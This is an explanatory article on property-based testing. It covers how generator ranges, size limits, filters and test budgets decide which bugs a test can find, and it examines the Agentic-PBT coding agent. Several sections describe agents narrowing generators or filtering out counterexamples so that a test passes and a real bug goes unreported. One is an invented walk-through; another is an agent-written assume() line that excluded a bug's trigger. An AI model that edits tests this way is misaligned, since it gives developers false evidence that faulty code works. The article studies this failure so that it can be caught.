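# Narrowed and biased input generators that let weak code pass property-based tests

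## How a property test works and why its generator decides what it can find

In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that must hold for every input the code accepts, and a library checks the rule on many randomly generated inputs. In an ordinary unit test, the programmer instead picks one input and writes down the expected answer, for example that a list-reversing function should return [3, 2, 1] for [1, 2, 3]. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing with a Haskell library of about 300 lines, and the Hypothesis library later brought it to Python. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, now write such tests too.

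A property-based test finds a bug only if one of its random inputs triggers it. The test's generator determines which inputs can come up and how often, so whoever writes the generator decides what the test can find.

### The parts of a property test

Reversing a list twice should give back the original list. As a Hypothesis test, that rule takes three lines:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
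def test_reverse(xs):
    assert reverse(reverse(xs)) == xs
```

The assertion in the last line is the property, a rule that the code must satisfy for every valid input. The expression inside `@given` is the generator (a "strategy" in Hypothesis), which produces the random inputs. This one produces lists of integers, including the empty list and lists with negative or repeated elements.

The test budget is the number of inputs that a test checks in one run. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both default to 100. Claessen and Hughes called the number "rather arbitrary", and Hypothesis' *API Reference* describes its default as a balance between running time and the chance of missing a bug. Hypothesis' developers also report finding new bugs in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, after several million inputs. When an input breaks the property, the library shrinks it by searching for a smaller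 input that still fails. For the false rule that every list equals its own reverse, QuickCheck's documentation shows a shrunk counterexample of [0, 1].

Many rules hold only under some condition, so both libraries also offer a filter (`==>` in QuickCheck, `assume()` in Hypothesis) that throws away generated inputs that don't meet the condition before the library checks the property on them. These inputs, called discards, don't use up the budget, because the library draws replacements up to a limit. The original QuickCheck tried at most 1,000 candidates and then reported how many valid ones it had checked, which was 64 in one run that Claessen and Hughes show. QuickCheck's source code now allows ten discards for each required test, or 1,000 discards by default.

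### What a passing run supports

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the claim behind such a test in one line. For a program f that takes inputs from a set X:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In words, for every input x that satisfies the precondition pre, the property P holds between x and the program's output f(x). In the list example, f is the reversing function, and P is the condition that reversing the output gives back the input. The only precondition is that the list is finite, a limit Claessen and Hughes place on their laws. This is sensible because Haskell allows infinite lists, and reversing one never ends.

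The test can't check every finite list, so it checks a sample. If 100 lists pass, the claim is true of those 100 lists, but this doesn't prove it for any other list. Any confidence about other lists is statistical and depends on how the generator drew the sample.

Suppose now that the reversing function silently drops one element from any list longer than fifty elements. Those lists are the bug's trigger region, the set of inputs on which it appears. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents write property tests, requires every planted bug to have such a region and to appear every time an input falls inside it. In the notation above, the region contains each x for which pre(x) is true and P(x, f(x)) is false.

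The trigger region therefore depends on the property as well as the bug. A function that returns its input unchanged does not reverse lists, yet applying it twice gives back the original list. Its trigger region for this property is empty, so no generator can expose it. Claessen and Hughes list two further laws that rule out this function and together define reversal completely: reversing a one-element list changes nothing, and reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. Weak properties are a separate problem from weak generators. The fault with long lists breaks the reverse-twice property whenever it occurs, so whether the test catches it depends on the generator.

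### The chance that every test misses

Let p be the probability that one generated input lands in the trigger region. A single test then misses the bug with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all n tests miss with probability

(1 − p)^n

Paul McKenney's textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the same formula for concurrency bugs that appear in only some runs.

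With p at 1%, a run of 100 tests misses the bug 37% of the time. Doubling the budget to 200 brings that down to 13%. (Jing and colleagues grade the difficulty of their bugs against a budget of 200, which they call the Hypothesis default; the library's current documentation gives 100.) Rarer triggers are much worse:

| Probability p per input | Miss chance, 100 tests | Miss chance, 200 tests | Miss chance, 10,000 tests | Tests for 95% detection |
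|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 13% | below 0.01% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | below 0.01% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 98% | 37% | 29,956 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | no number suffices |

The last column, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of detection, is about 3/p when p is small. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), where ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. For a 99% chance of detection at a failure rate of 1%, McKenney's book gives 458 runs.

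After n passing tests, one can say with 95% confidence that p, the share of generated inputs that trigger a bug, is below about 3/n. For the default 100 tests that bound is 3%, so a bug that affects 2% of generated inputs is consistent with the message "OK, passed 100 tests". The bound also applies only to the inputs the generator draws, which may have little in common with what users will give the program.

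Real libraries don't strictly follow the independence assumption. QuickCheck has a size parameter that limits how long a list or how large a number its generators can produce. Claessen and Hughes added it partly because a naive generator for tree-shaped data had only a 50% chance of ever finishing. Each run starts with small inputs and the limit grows, so p changes from test to test and the miss probability becomes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a given average p, this product is never larger than (1 − p)^n, so the variation alone doesn't make a miss more likely. Hypothesis departs further from the formula because it also replays earlier inputs with parts altered and uses constants from the source code under test, which can make it considerably better than blind sampling at finding some bugs. The numbers in the table are therefore a guide to scale, except for the bottom row, which is exact.

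Rerunning a test also adds little information if every run draws the same inputs. Hypothesis does this by default on continuous-integration servers, which rerun a project's tests after each change. It derives its random seed from the test function, so the inputs stay the same until someone edits the test or upgrades Hypothesis or Python.

### Narrowed and biased generators

Hypothesis' *Domain and distribution* distinguishes a strategy's domain, the set of inputs it can produce, from its distribution, the probability of each input. Generators can fail in either respect.

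A narrowed generator cannot produce some valid inputs. For example, changing the strategy in the reverse test to `st.lists(st.integers(), max_size=50)` excludes every list with more than 50 elements. The fault that only longer lists trigger now has p = 0, so the test would not find it even with a budget of a billion inputs. The test may still be good at catching other bugs that shorter lists can trigger.

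A biased generator can produce every valid input but draws some kinds so rarely that a default run is unlikely to include them. If a fault appears only in lists longer than fifty elements, and one generated list in ten thousand is that long, a run of 100 tests misses the fault 99% of the time. Running more tests helps in this case, and 30,000 would probably find it. At the default number of tests, though, the results from biased and narrowed generators look nearly identical, and telling them apart requires either reading the generator or drawing a far larger sample.

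Running more tests is easily confused with testing a wider range of inputs, and QuickCheck's size parameter shows the difference. CS SYD's *Property testing in depth* (2020) gives a one-line example in which QuickCheck checks the false rule that every whole number is below 100 and reports 100 passed tests. By default, the size runs from 0 to 99, and the generated numbers stay within it. Raising the number of tests to 10,000 doesn't expose the error, because QuickCheck cycles through the same sizes a hundred times. Raising the maximum size, which is a separate setting, does help. The size also limits the length of lists. In a default run without discards, the first 51 tests can't trigger a fault that affects only lists longer than fifty, and none of the tests could trigger one that began at a hundred elements. The limit can hide faults without anyone intending it to, since small inputs keep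 test suites fast and people stop running slow ones.

The type of the data can make the domain even smaller. If a Haskell programmer leaves a type in a property unspecified, the interactive interpreter may choose a type with only one value. QuickCheck's documentation gives an example in which the false property that any two values are equal passes 100 tests. The false property that a list equals its own reverse would also pass, because a list of identical elements is the same when reversed.

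QuickCheck leaves the distribution of inputs to the programmer and provides tools for setting how often each alternative comes up. The Hypothesis developers deliberately withhold that control because they think people tune inputs towards the bugs they already suspect and can weaken a test without noticing. This removes the most direct way to bias a generator, but programmers still choose the domain and can make it too narrow. The developers advise them to use the most general strategy available and to add size limits only after seeing a substantial slowdown.

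### Honest restrictions and harmful ones

A generator should leave out inputs that the code isn't required to handle, because a failure on one of them is a false alarm, meaning a test failure caused by an invalid input or a wrong property rather than a bug in the code. The reverse test can leave out infinite lists, but it should not leave out lists longer than fifty if the function is documented to reverse any finite list.

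The two restrictions can look the same in code. If the function were documented to reverse only lists of up to fifty elements, `max_size=50` would be correct, and a test without it would raise false alarms. So a reviewer can't judge the restriction from the generator alone. They also need to know whether the excluded inputs satisfy pre(x), and they have to learn that from a specification or from whoever decides what the function is for.

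A generator that draws invalid inputs is also easier to notice than one that omits valid inputs. Invalid inputs tend to make tests fail, and somebody then has to look at the failures, whereas omitted inputs cause no failures.

Filters need particular care because they change p, which becomes the probability that an input lies in the trigger region given that it passed the filter. A filter can raise p by removing mostly harmless inputs, or lower it, even to zero. Hypothesis' *Details and advanced features* warns that anyone who throws inputs away risks testing far less than they think, and recommends building the restriction into the strategy where possible. Hypothesis also fails a test when too few inputs survive the filter, and it raises a health check named `filter_too_much` when there are too many discards, though a programmer can suppress that check with one setting. Both safeguards depend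 on how many inputs are discarded, not which ones. Suppose a bug appears only on lists longer than fifty, which make up 1% of what the generator draws. A filter that removes exactly those lists lowers p from 1% to zero but discards only about one input in a hundred, far too few to set off either safeguard.

### When one agent writes both the code and the generator

A reviewer might think, before seeing any tests, that there is a 50% chance the reversing function has the fault with long lists. Correct code always passes, while faulty code passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a generated input triggers the fault. If p is 1% and all 100 tests pass, the reviewer's estimate of a fault should fall to about 27%. If p is zero, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the faulty function was certain to pass as well.

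A passing result does not show p. An agent that writes both the function and its generator sets p, knowingly or not, and it reports the same 100 passed tests whether the code is right or the generator never reaches the inputs where it is wrong. An agent that knows about the fault can hide it by adding `max_size=50`. But an agent that never thought about long lists while writing the function may also overlook them while writing the generator, so the same blind spot produces both the bug and the test that misses it. To tell correct code from a generator that misses the fault, a reviewer has to look at the inputs themselves. They can do this, for instance, through labels, which are names a tester attaches to inputs so that the library can report the share of each kind, or through required coverage, which sets a minimum for such a share.

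## A quicksort that loses duplicates, tested with seven generators

A small faulty function from Jing and colleagues shows how much the generator matters when the code and the property stay the same. The function is a version of quicksort, which picks one element of a list as the pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and sorts each part in the same way:

```python
def qsort(xs):
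    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot = xs[0]
    return (qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x < pivot]) + [pivot]
            + qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x > pivot]))

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert is_sorted(ys) and same_multiset(xs, ys)
```

The second comparison should be `x >= pivot`. As written, any other element equal to the pivot goes into neither part and is lost. Given [3, 1, 3, 2], the function uses the first 3 as the pivot, puts 1 and 2 in the lower part, drops the second 3, and returns [1, 2, 3].

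### Which lists trigger the bug

The function fails exactly on lists that contain a repeated value. If all the values differ, every element except the pivot goes into one of the two parts, so the function keeps them all. If a value occurs twice, both copies compare the same way with any other pivot, so they go into the same part. The parts get shorter at each step, so eventually one copy becomes the pivot and the function loses the other. The output is always the distinct values in increasing order, or `sorted(set(xs))` in Python.

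The property requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements the same number of times. The output here is always in order, so only the permutation half can fail, and a test of order alone would pass under any generator. Matela (2017), in *test-sort.hs*, tests the same fault in Haskell, with separate properties for the order and the count of each element. All seven tests below use the full property.

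### The results

The first four tests use Hypothesis strategies. The other three use QuickCheck generators that draw ten whole numbers independently, with every number in the range equally likely, so their chances of success can be calculated.

| Generator | Test budget | Share of lists with a duplicate | Chance of catching the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lists: `st.lists(st.integers())` | 100 | varies with Hypothesis' search | Hypothesis finds [0, 0] |
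| Unique elements: `st.lists(st.integers(), unique=True)` | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Length at most 1: `st.lists(st.integers(), max_size=1)` | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary lists with the filter `assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))` | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten values from 0 to 99: `vectorOf 10 (choose (0, 99))` | 100 | 37% | above 99.99% |
| Ten values from a million: `vectorOf 10 (choose (0, 999999))` | 100 | 0.0045% | 0.45% |
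| Ten values from 0 to 99, fewer tests | 5 | 37% | 90% |

The result in the first row comes from Hypothesis' *README.md*, which uses `sorted(set(ls))` as its example of a broken sort and reports [0, 0] as the simplest failing input. The faulty quicksort gives the same output as that function on every list, so it fails on the same inputs.

Hypothesis finds this bug because of how it chooses integers. If it drew ten elements uniformly from all 64-bit integers, about one list in 4 × 10¹⁷ would contain a duplicate. Instead, according to Hypothesis, `integers()` mixes numbers of different bit lengths, and the library copies parts of earlier inputs to catch bugs that need two equal values.

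The three generators with a zero can't produce a duplicate, so they miss this bug at any budget, but they differ in which other bugs they can catch. Hypothesis' *Testing performance optimizations* describes a faulty merge sort that drops the elements left over when one half runs out. Its simplest failing input is also [0, 0], but it loses an element from every list of two or more. A test with unique elements would still catch it, on a list such as [0, 1], and so would the test with the filter, but the length limit would hide it. A programmer therefore can't tell from the counterexample [0, 0] alone whether duplicates have anything to do with the bug.

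A passing run gives little sign of how the generator is restricted. Adding the duplicate filter to the 0-to-99 generator would discard 37% of the lists, so QuickCheck would need about 159 draws to get 100 lists through the filter. The number of discards would be far below its limit, and it would report 100 passed tests as usual. A very small domain is sometimes easier to notice. In Hypothesis, for example, a test on the integers from 0 to 19 stops after 20 inputs because there are no more to try. If the length-one test also limited its elements to 0 to 9, only eleven lists would remain, and the run would probably stop well short of 100.

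### How a wider range can hide the bug

For ten values drawn from N equally likely ones, the chance that they all differ is

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − 9/N)

because the second value has to avoid the first, the third has to avoid the first two, and so on. With N = 100 this comes to 63%, which leaves 37% for lists with a duplicate. For large N the chance of a duplicate is close to 45/N, since ten elements form 45 pairs and each pair matches with probability 1/N. Every tenfold widening of the range therefore makes duplicates about ten times rarer:

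| Number of possible values | Lists with a duplicate | Chance of catching the bug in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | above 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 0.045% | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045% | 0.45% |

The generator in the bottom row can produce every list that the top one can, and far more, but it is much worse at detecting this bug. It needs about 67,000 tests for a 95% chance of detection, whereas the 0-to-99 generator needs seven. A reviewer who compared only their domains would wrongly think that the wider range made the test stronger. Longer lists would also produce more duplicates, but each would need about 965 elements to bring the share of lists with duplicates back to 37%.

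The 0-to-99 generator isn't better in general, though. It never draws a negative number or an empty list, so it would miss a bug that affected only those. Hypothesis' developers advise using the most general strategy, but that works better in Hypothesis than it would here, because their library is designed to generate unusual inputs often and a uniform generator isn't.

One of Python's own tests for its built-in sort, in *test sort*, deliberately narrows the inputs to lists of up to nine elements drawn from only three distinct values. It checks whether equal elements keep their original order, and it tries all 29,524 such lists. According to a comment in the code, this can provoke edge cases that "randomization is unlikely to find". All but 16 of the lists contain a duplicate, so the faulty quicksort would fail on nearly all of them.

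### Filtering away the counterexamples

An example in Hypothesis' documentation shows how a false claim can come to pass its test. The claim is that the sum of a list of integers is always positive:

```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sum_is_positive(xs):
    assert sum(xs) > 0
```

1. The test fails on the empty list, whose sum is 0.
2. Adding `assume(xs)` discards empty lists, and the test now fails on [0].
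3. Adding `assume(all(x > 0 for x in xs))` discards every list that contains a zero or a negative number, and the test passes.

With both filters in place, the test checks that a non-empty list of positive integers has a positive sum. This is true, but much weaker than the claim in the test's unchanged name. In the notation of the previous section, each filter strengthens the precondition pre(x) and leaves the property P as it was. The last filter also removes far more than the counterexample that prompted it. For example, the test no longer checks [5, −1], even though that list has a positive sum.

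The documentation uses the example for a different purpose, to show that Hypothesis can find valid inputs even under a demanding filter. The filter is then tightened to require more than ten elements, all positive. According to the documentation's estimate, blind sampling would find fewer than one such list in a thousand tries. The output shown in Hypothesis' older documentation contains six lists, which was enough for the library to accept the test. So a good search for valid inputs can also keep a heavily filtered test passing, in that case on six inputs where the programmer might have assumed a hundred.

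In the extreme case, a test filters its inputs by the same property it checks. A test that assumes `sum(xs) > 0` and then asserts `sum(xs) > 0` can never fail. The duplicate filter on the quicksort test has the same effect, because the function is wrong exactly on lists with duplicates and the filter discards exactly those lists. This is harder to notice because a line that asks for distinct elements looks like an ordinary statement about valid input. Jing and colleagues found such a line, `assume(val1 != val2)`, in an agent-written test for a bug that only duplicate values trigger.

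Filtering out a counterexample can also be right. An example in the Hypothesis documentation tests that negating a floating-point number twice gives back the same number, and the test fails on NaN ("not a number"). The example then filters out NaN, with the explanation "Also the test will fail and we want it to pass." Someone hiding a bug could give the same reason, but this filter is justified because floating-point arithmetic defines NaN as unequal to itself, so the assertion would fail even if negation worked correctly. The programmer could also have kept NaN in the test and changed the comparison to treat two NaNs as equal.

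### When each edit is legitimate

Six kinds of edit to a test can prevent it from triggering a bug. A reviewer could easily accept the reasons in the third column.

| Edit | Example in the quicksort test | Plausible reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Draw from a million values rather than a hundred | "Covers more values" | Whether equal values are valid, and how often the generator draws them |
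| Size | `max_size=1` | "Keeps the tests fast" | A documented maximum length |
| Uniqueness | `unique=True` | "These are ID numbers" | Whether callers may pass repeated values |
| Filter | `assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))` | "Skips unwanted inputs" | Whether the discarded lists are valid input |
| Weights | Draw a list with unique elements 999 times in 1,000 | "Concentrates on typical data" | The share of lists that contain a duplicate |
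| Budget | 5 tests instead of 100 | "The build is too slow" | The running time and the chance of a miss |

The specification can show whether two of the edits, uniqueness and the filter, are correct. If, under the specification, the function sorts customer numbers and no number appears twice, both edits are correct. If the function must sort any list of integers, both hide a bug. The specification might instead require the distinct values in order, as the Unix command `sort -u` produces. Then the quicksort is right and the permutation property is wrong, so the failure on [0, 0] is a false alarm. The programmer should correct the property, for example by comparing the output with the set of input values, and leave the generator alone. All three cases start with the same counterexample, and the duplicate filter makes the test pass in each.

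The word "unwanted" is therefore worth questioning in a review. Hypothesis' *Adapting strategies* uses the word when describing `.filter()` and `assume()`, which it presents as ordinary tools. An input may be unwanted because the function doesn't have to handle it, or only because it makes the test fail. Whoever writes a filter should be able to point to the sentence in the specification that rules out the discarded inputs.

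The specification must also justify any limit on size, and it is hard to imagine a sorting function specified only for lists of at most one element. Such a limit makes sense only in an extra test of the simplest cases, run alongside a general test. A limit of twenty elements would do little harm here, because lists that short can still contain duplicates.

If tests run too slowly, Hypothesis recommends changing settings such as the number of tests before restricting the inputs. The quicksort results support this. Cutting the 0-to-99 test from 100 inputs to five leaves a 90% chance of catching the bug, while limiting the input length to one leaves no chance. But running so few tests is tolerable only because that generator produces duplicates so often. With a million possible values, five tests would catch the bug about once in 4,400 runs.

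It can be legitimate to narrow or widen a generator's range of values. A function that sorts exam marks may only ever receive numbers from 0 to 100, which the specification can confirm. Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference* notes that the library's text strategy leaves out surrogate characters by default. These are Unicode codes that don't represent characters on their own, and a programmer whose function has to handle them must widen the range.

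Widening the range to a million is different because every number in it may be valid. Changing the weights can also leave every valid input possible. Suppose a QuickCheck generator draws a list with unique elements 999 times in 1,000 and uses the 0-to-99 generator the rest of the time. Only about 0.04% of its lists would contain a duplicate, so 100 tests would catch the bug less than 4% of the time. The specification doesn't forbid either edit, but it does establish that lists with duplicates are valid, so a reviewer can ask whether they make up at least the 3% or so of generated lists that a run of 100 tests needs.

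The specification doesn't set the number of tests either, but it matters whether each run draws new inputs. With new inputs, the five-test version misses the bug in one run out of ten, and two runs in a row both miss it only about 1% of the time. If a build server repeats the same five inputs, a second run can't catch a bug that the first run missed.

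## Agentic-PBT: how revising false alarms can narrow a generator

When a coding agent runs a property test it wrote and the test fails, it can report a bug, or it can decide that the test was wrong and change it, often with a tighter range, a size limit or a filter. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) describe such an agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* and publish its full prompt. Naziri and colleagues call the agent Agentic-PBT. It consists of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, and a 290-line prompt that tells it to look for bugs in an existing Python file, module or function.

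### The loop from a failure back to the generator

The agent follows six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a function.
2. Read the target's source code and documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code claims to have, in its documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. Read the callers to learn which inputs the target expects.
4. Write Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties.
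5. Run the tests and triage the results.
6. Write a bug report for each failure that looks genuine.

The loop starts at step 5, where the agent asks of each failure whether it can reproduce the problem, whether the failing input represents realistic use, whether the code is really claimed to have the property, and whether the problem would affect users. If it decides the failure is a false alarm, it goes back to step 4, revises the test and runs it again.

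The prompt suggests making the revision with a bound such as `st.integers(min_value=...)`, a call to `.filter(...)`, or `assume(...)`. All three remove inputs, but a false alarm can also come from a wrong property. When the agent tested the Easter function of python-dateutil, a date library, it assumed that the result is always a Sunday. The test failed for the Julian calendar, the agent reported a bug, and the maintainers replied that they intended this behaviour because the function supports different calendar systems. If the agent had recognized the false alarm and removed the Julian option from its strategy, the test would have passed but would no longer have checked that calendar. Correcting the property would have been the better repair. According to Naziri and colleagues, the agent may revise either the strategy or the property, but the prompt's three suggestions point towards the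 generator.

### Sound but incomplete strategies

Maaz and colleagues ask the agent for strategies that are sound, meaning that they draw only inputs the code expects, and complete, meaning that they draw all such inputs. If V is the set of valid inputs and G is the set that the strategy can produce, then

sound: G ⊆ V

complete: V ⊆ G

An unsound strategy can cause false alarms, and an incomplete one is a narrowed generator. A biased generator still counts as complete.

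An agent that knew V exactly could satisfy both conditions, but it has to infer V from documentation and callers, and for some inputs it has to guess. In those cases it is told to "prefer writing sound but incomplete properties" and that "90% is good enough", so it should leave out any input it is unsure about.

Reading a function's callers gives the agent limited help in identifying false alarms. The rubric treats a failure as a false alarm if all callers validate their input before it reaches the function. This makes sense for an internal helper, whose callers are all in the same codebase. But the prompt prioritizes public functions, and most callers of a public library function are in other people's programs, where the agent can't see them.

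Two other instructions discourage narrowing. The agent should not constrain strategies unnecessarily. The prompt's example of such a constraint is a list strategy with `max_size=100` where the code has no such limit. The agent should also check that a passing test is meaningful, which includes calling the function on diverse inputs rather than trivial ones.

The first of these has only partly worked. One of the sample reports from Maaz and colleagues concerns a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. The agent's test limits the dictionary to `max_size=100`, although the function's code contains no such limit. The test still found a bug, because the function returns the same chunk repeatedly and a dictionary with two entries is enough to show it. The Hypothesis developers, who turned the agent into a general command for writing tests, also report that models tend to cap the length of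 lists even when the property should hold at every length. An explicit instruction against this has not entirely solved the problem.

A generator's bounds can also come from an example in the prompt. In a run transcribed in Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, the agent tested a NumPy function that draws samples from the Wald distribution. It found that the mean and the scale only have to be positive, then drew both from between 10⁻¹⁰ and one million. The prompt's quick reference uses the same two bounds in its sample strategy for positive numbers. The test found that the function sometimes returns zero, though every sample should be positive. In another run, the agent drew means of 100 million and above and got negative samples. The test in the transcript can't produce means that large, and it caught the bug only because some inputs within its range also trigger it.

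The check on passing tests has caught real mistakes. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a run in which a test passed, but the agent noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed errors. Removing the wrapper exposed a bug. But the check isn't reliable. The printed version of the Easter test has the same defect. Its assertions sit inside a block that ignores every exception, so the test can't fail on any input, even though the report lists the year 2480 as a failing input.

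### How a real bug disappears

An invented example shows what happens when the agent misjudges a failure. The function should shorten a text to a given width, and it marks the cut with three dots:

```python
def shorten(text, width):
    """Cut text to at most width characters, for any width from 0 to 99."""
    if len(text) <= width:
        return text
    return text[:width - 3] + "..."
```

@given(st.text(), st.integers(0, 99))
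def test_shorten(text, width):
    assert len(shorten(text, width)) <= width
```

The function is wrong for widths of 0, 1 and 2 whenever the text is longer than the width. The loop could then run as follows:

1. The test fails. Hypothesis shrinks the input to the text "0" and the width 0, for which the function returns three dots instead of nothing.
2. The agent looks at the callers, finds that they all pass widths of 20 or more, and classes a width of zero as an unrealistic edge case. This is a mistake, because the documentation allows it.
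3. The agent changes the strategy to `st.integers(3, 99)`, on the grounds that the dots need three characters. The test passes.
4. The agent checks that the passing test is meaningful. The test calls the real function with varied texts and 97 different widths, and it asserts the documented property, so nothing looks wrong.
5. No failure remains, so the agent writes no bug report.

The bug is worse than it looks from the shrunk input. With a width of 2, `width - 3` is −1, and Python reads `text[:-1]` as everything except the last character. Cutting a 100-character text to "at most 2" therefore returns 102 characters. Shrunk inputs are often empty or zero values that look unlike real use. During triage, asking whether an input is realistic can therefore give the wrong answer for a shrunk example when it would have given the right one for the original.

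The revised strategy keeps 97% of the valid widths, more than the 90% specified in the prompt. The missing 3% contains the whole trigger region, so p is now zero. Bugs often occur at the edges of the valid range, where it is also least clear whether an input is valid. A rule that drops doubtful inputs will therefore tend to exclude a disproportionate share of the inputs that trigger bugs. Readers of the finished test see a plausible lower bound, with no sign that it was added in response to a failure.

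### Why the design favours silence

Maaz and colleagues wanted to limit false alarms because somebody has to read every report. They write that useful developer tools present few incorrect reports, and that they didn't want to burden package maintainers unnecessarily. In a later phase of the project, three experts reviewed each high-priority bug, averaging one hour per bug. The team dropped any bug that one of the three was unsure about, and checked the rest themselves before filing any.

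This caution is reasonable because the agent produced 984 reports, and 44% of a reviewed sample were invalid. If that rate held for all the reports, forwarding every one would have sent maintainers more than 400 invalid reports.

Incomplete tests also do little harm when the only aim is to find bugs. A missed bug leaves the package as it was, and the agent's prompt ends with the statement that one real bug is worth more than 100 passing tests. Incomplete tests matter more when they stay in the project. The Hypothesis developers' command adds its tests to the project's suite, after a similar step in which the model reflects on failures and rewrites tests that it considers wrong. A passing test in that suite is evidence that the code works, but the evidence is weaker than it looks if the generator has been narrowed.

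In one respect, the reviewers' caution was less risky than the agent's. Maaz and colleagues published all the reports, including those they judged invalid, so a maintainer can still find a bug the reviewers wrongly rejected. When the agent filters out an input, there may be no report to check.

### What 984 reports can measure

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They chose 30 of the packages themselves, including NumPy, pandas and parts of the standard library, and sampled the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent reported problems in 786 modules, at a cost of $5.56 per report.

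To estimate how many reports were valid, the team had the model score all of them, discarded the bottom fifth, and drew 50 at random from the rest. Two authors judged each one. At first they agreed only moderately better than chance (κ = 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled their differences by discussion. They concluded that 56% were valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and that 32% were both valid and worth reporting. With a stricter scoring rubric, 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports were valid. The team sent five bugs to maintainers, who merged patches for three.

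The 56% is an estimate of precision, the share of reports that are correct. It can't reveal how many bugs the agent filtered out, because those bugs never became reports. Precision can even rise as losses grow. Suppose two agents each meet 100 failures caused by bugs and 100 false alarms:

| | Cautious agent | Very cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs dismissed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms dismissed | 80 | 95 |
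| Reports written | 100 | 45 |
| Precision | 80% | 89% |
| Real bugs reported | 80 | 40 |

The very cautious agent has the better precision and finds half as many bugs. A reviewer who saw only the reports would prefer it.

The 147 modules without a report pose the same problem. Their code may be correct, the agent may have chosen weak properties, or it may have narrowed a generator until the test passed. Reviewing reports can't distinguish these cases. Doing so would require either a record of every failure the agent dismissed or a set of bugs with known locations, such as the 365 that Jing and colleagues planted for their benchmark.

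The bugs that Maaz and colleagues did report also give little evidence of how wide the generators were. One function gave every list the same hash, and another left out a closing parenthesis in every colour code it produced, so almost any generator would have caught these two bugs.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied a similar revision loop for ordinary unit tests in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They injected faults into 145 past code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed and covered the changed lines. Between 2.4% and 4.8% of the final tests, depending on the project, still failed because of the fault. Ordinary generation tools accept only tests that pass, so they would have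 discarded these tests even though they had found the bug. Another 8% to 17% passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, so they would later have obstructed a fix.

That acceptance rule is stricter than Agentic-PBT's loop, which lets the agent keep a failing test and report it, so the percentages can't be used to estimate Agentic-PBT's losses. They do show that treating a failure as a defect in the test discards real detections, even when no one intends to hide anything.

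### Ten programs in five domains

Naziri and colleagues (October 2026) ran Agentic-PBT on targets beyond ordinary Python libraries: two deep learning libraries (JAX and PyTorch), two databases (PostgreSQL and ArangoDB), two system programs (OpenSSH and the job scheduler cronie), two compilers (GCC and Clang) and two engines that serve language models (vLLM and SGLang). They changed only the 32 lines of the prompt about locating and reading the target, so the false-alarm loop and the preference for soundness stayed in place.

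With Claude Opus 5 as the model, they filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109, of which 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed independently. The remaining 65 were new and came from all ten programs. Maintainers rejected three reports and had not yet ruled on 68. Of the 180 reports, 156 concerned wrong results rather than crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions, so much of the detection depended on the agent's properties.

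The three rejections make the tests look more precise than they are. In a separate sample of 30 distinct failures from the agent's finished tests, Naziri and colleagues judged only nine to be real bugs. The reports did better because a second agent first discarded the failures it considered false, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining candidate before filing it. They acknowledge that they didn't review the discarded failures, so the study doesn't count the real bugs lost at that stage either.

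The researchers also compared the tests with fuzzers, programs that feed software many generated inputs and mostly look for crashes. They ran each tool for 12 hours on 20 processor cores and counted the branches, or alternative paths at decision points in the code, that its inputs reached. Agentic-PBT reached 73% to 79% as many branches as the leading fuzzer on the compilers and 85% as many on PostgreSQL.

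The agent wrote tests for only 30 documented features of each program, out of 1,000 for GCC, 487 for Clang and 634 for PostgreSQL, while the fuzzers exercised the whole program. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than narrow generators, though they could also explain part of it. On PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, Agentic-PBT covered 1.1 times as many branches as one fuzzer and 1.4 times as many as the other. This is a fairer comparison of the generators, and it provides no evidence that the agent's were unusually narrow.

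Branch coverage wouldn't show whether a generator is too narrow. A list such as [2, 1, 3] exercises every branch of the faulty quicksort without revealing that it drops duplicates. A generator that produces only unique elements could therefore reach full coverage and never find that bug.

The crash counts are just as hard to interpret. On the two compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and Agentic-PBT found four, with none in common. The 23 that Agentic-PBT missed show that its tests left many failing inputs untried, but the agent wasn't looking for crashes. Its own four came from property tests that happened to crash the compiler. The agent also tested only 30 features, and a crash in any other feature is no evidence of how it narrowed the generators it wrote.

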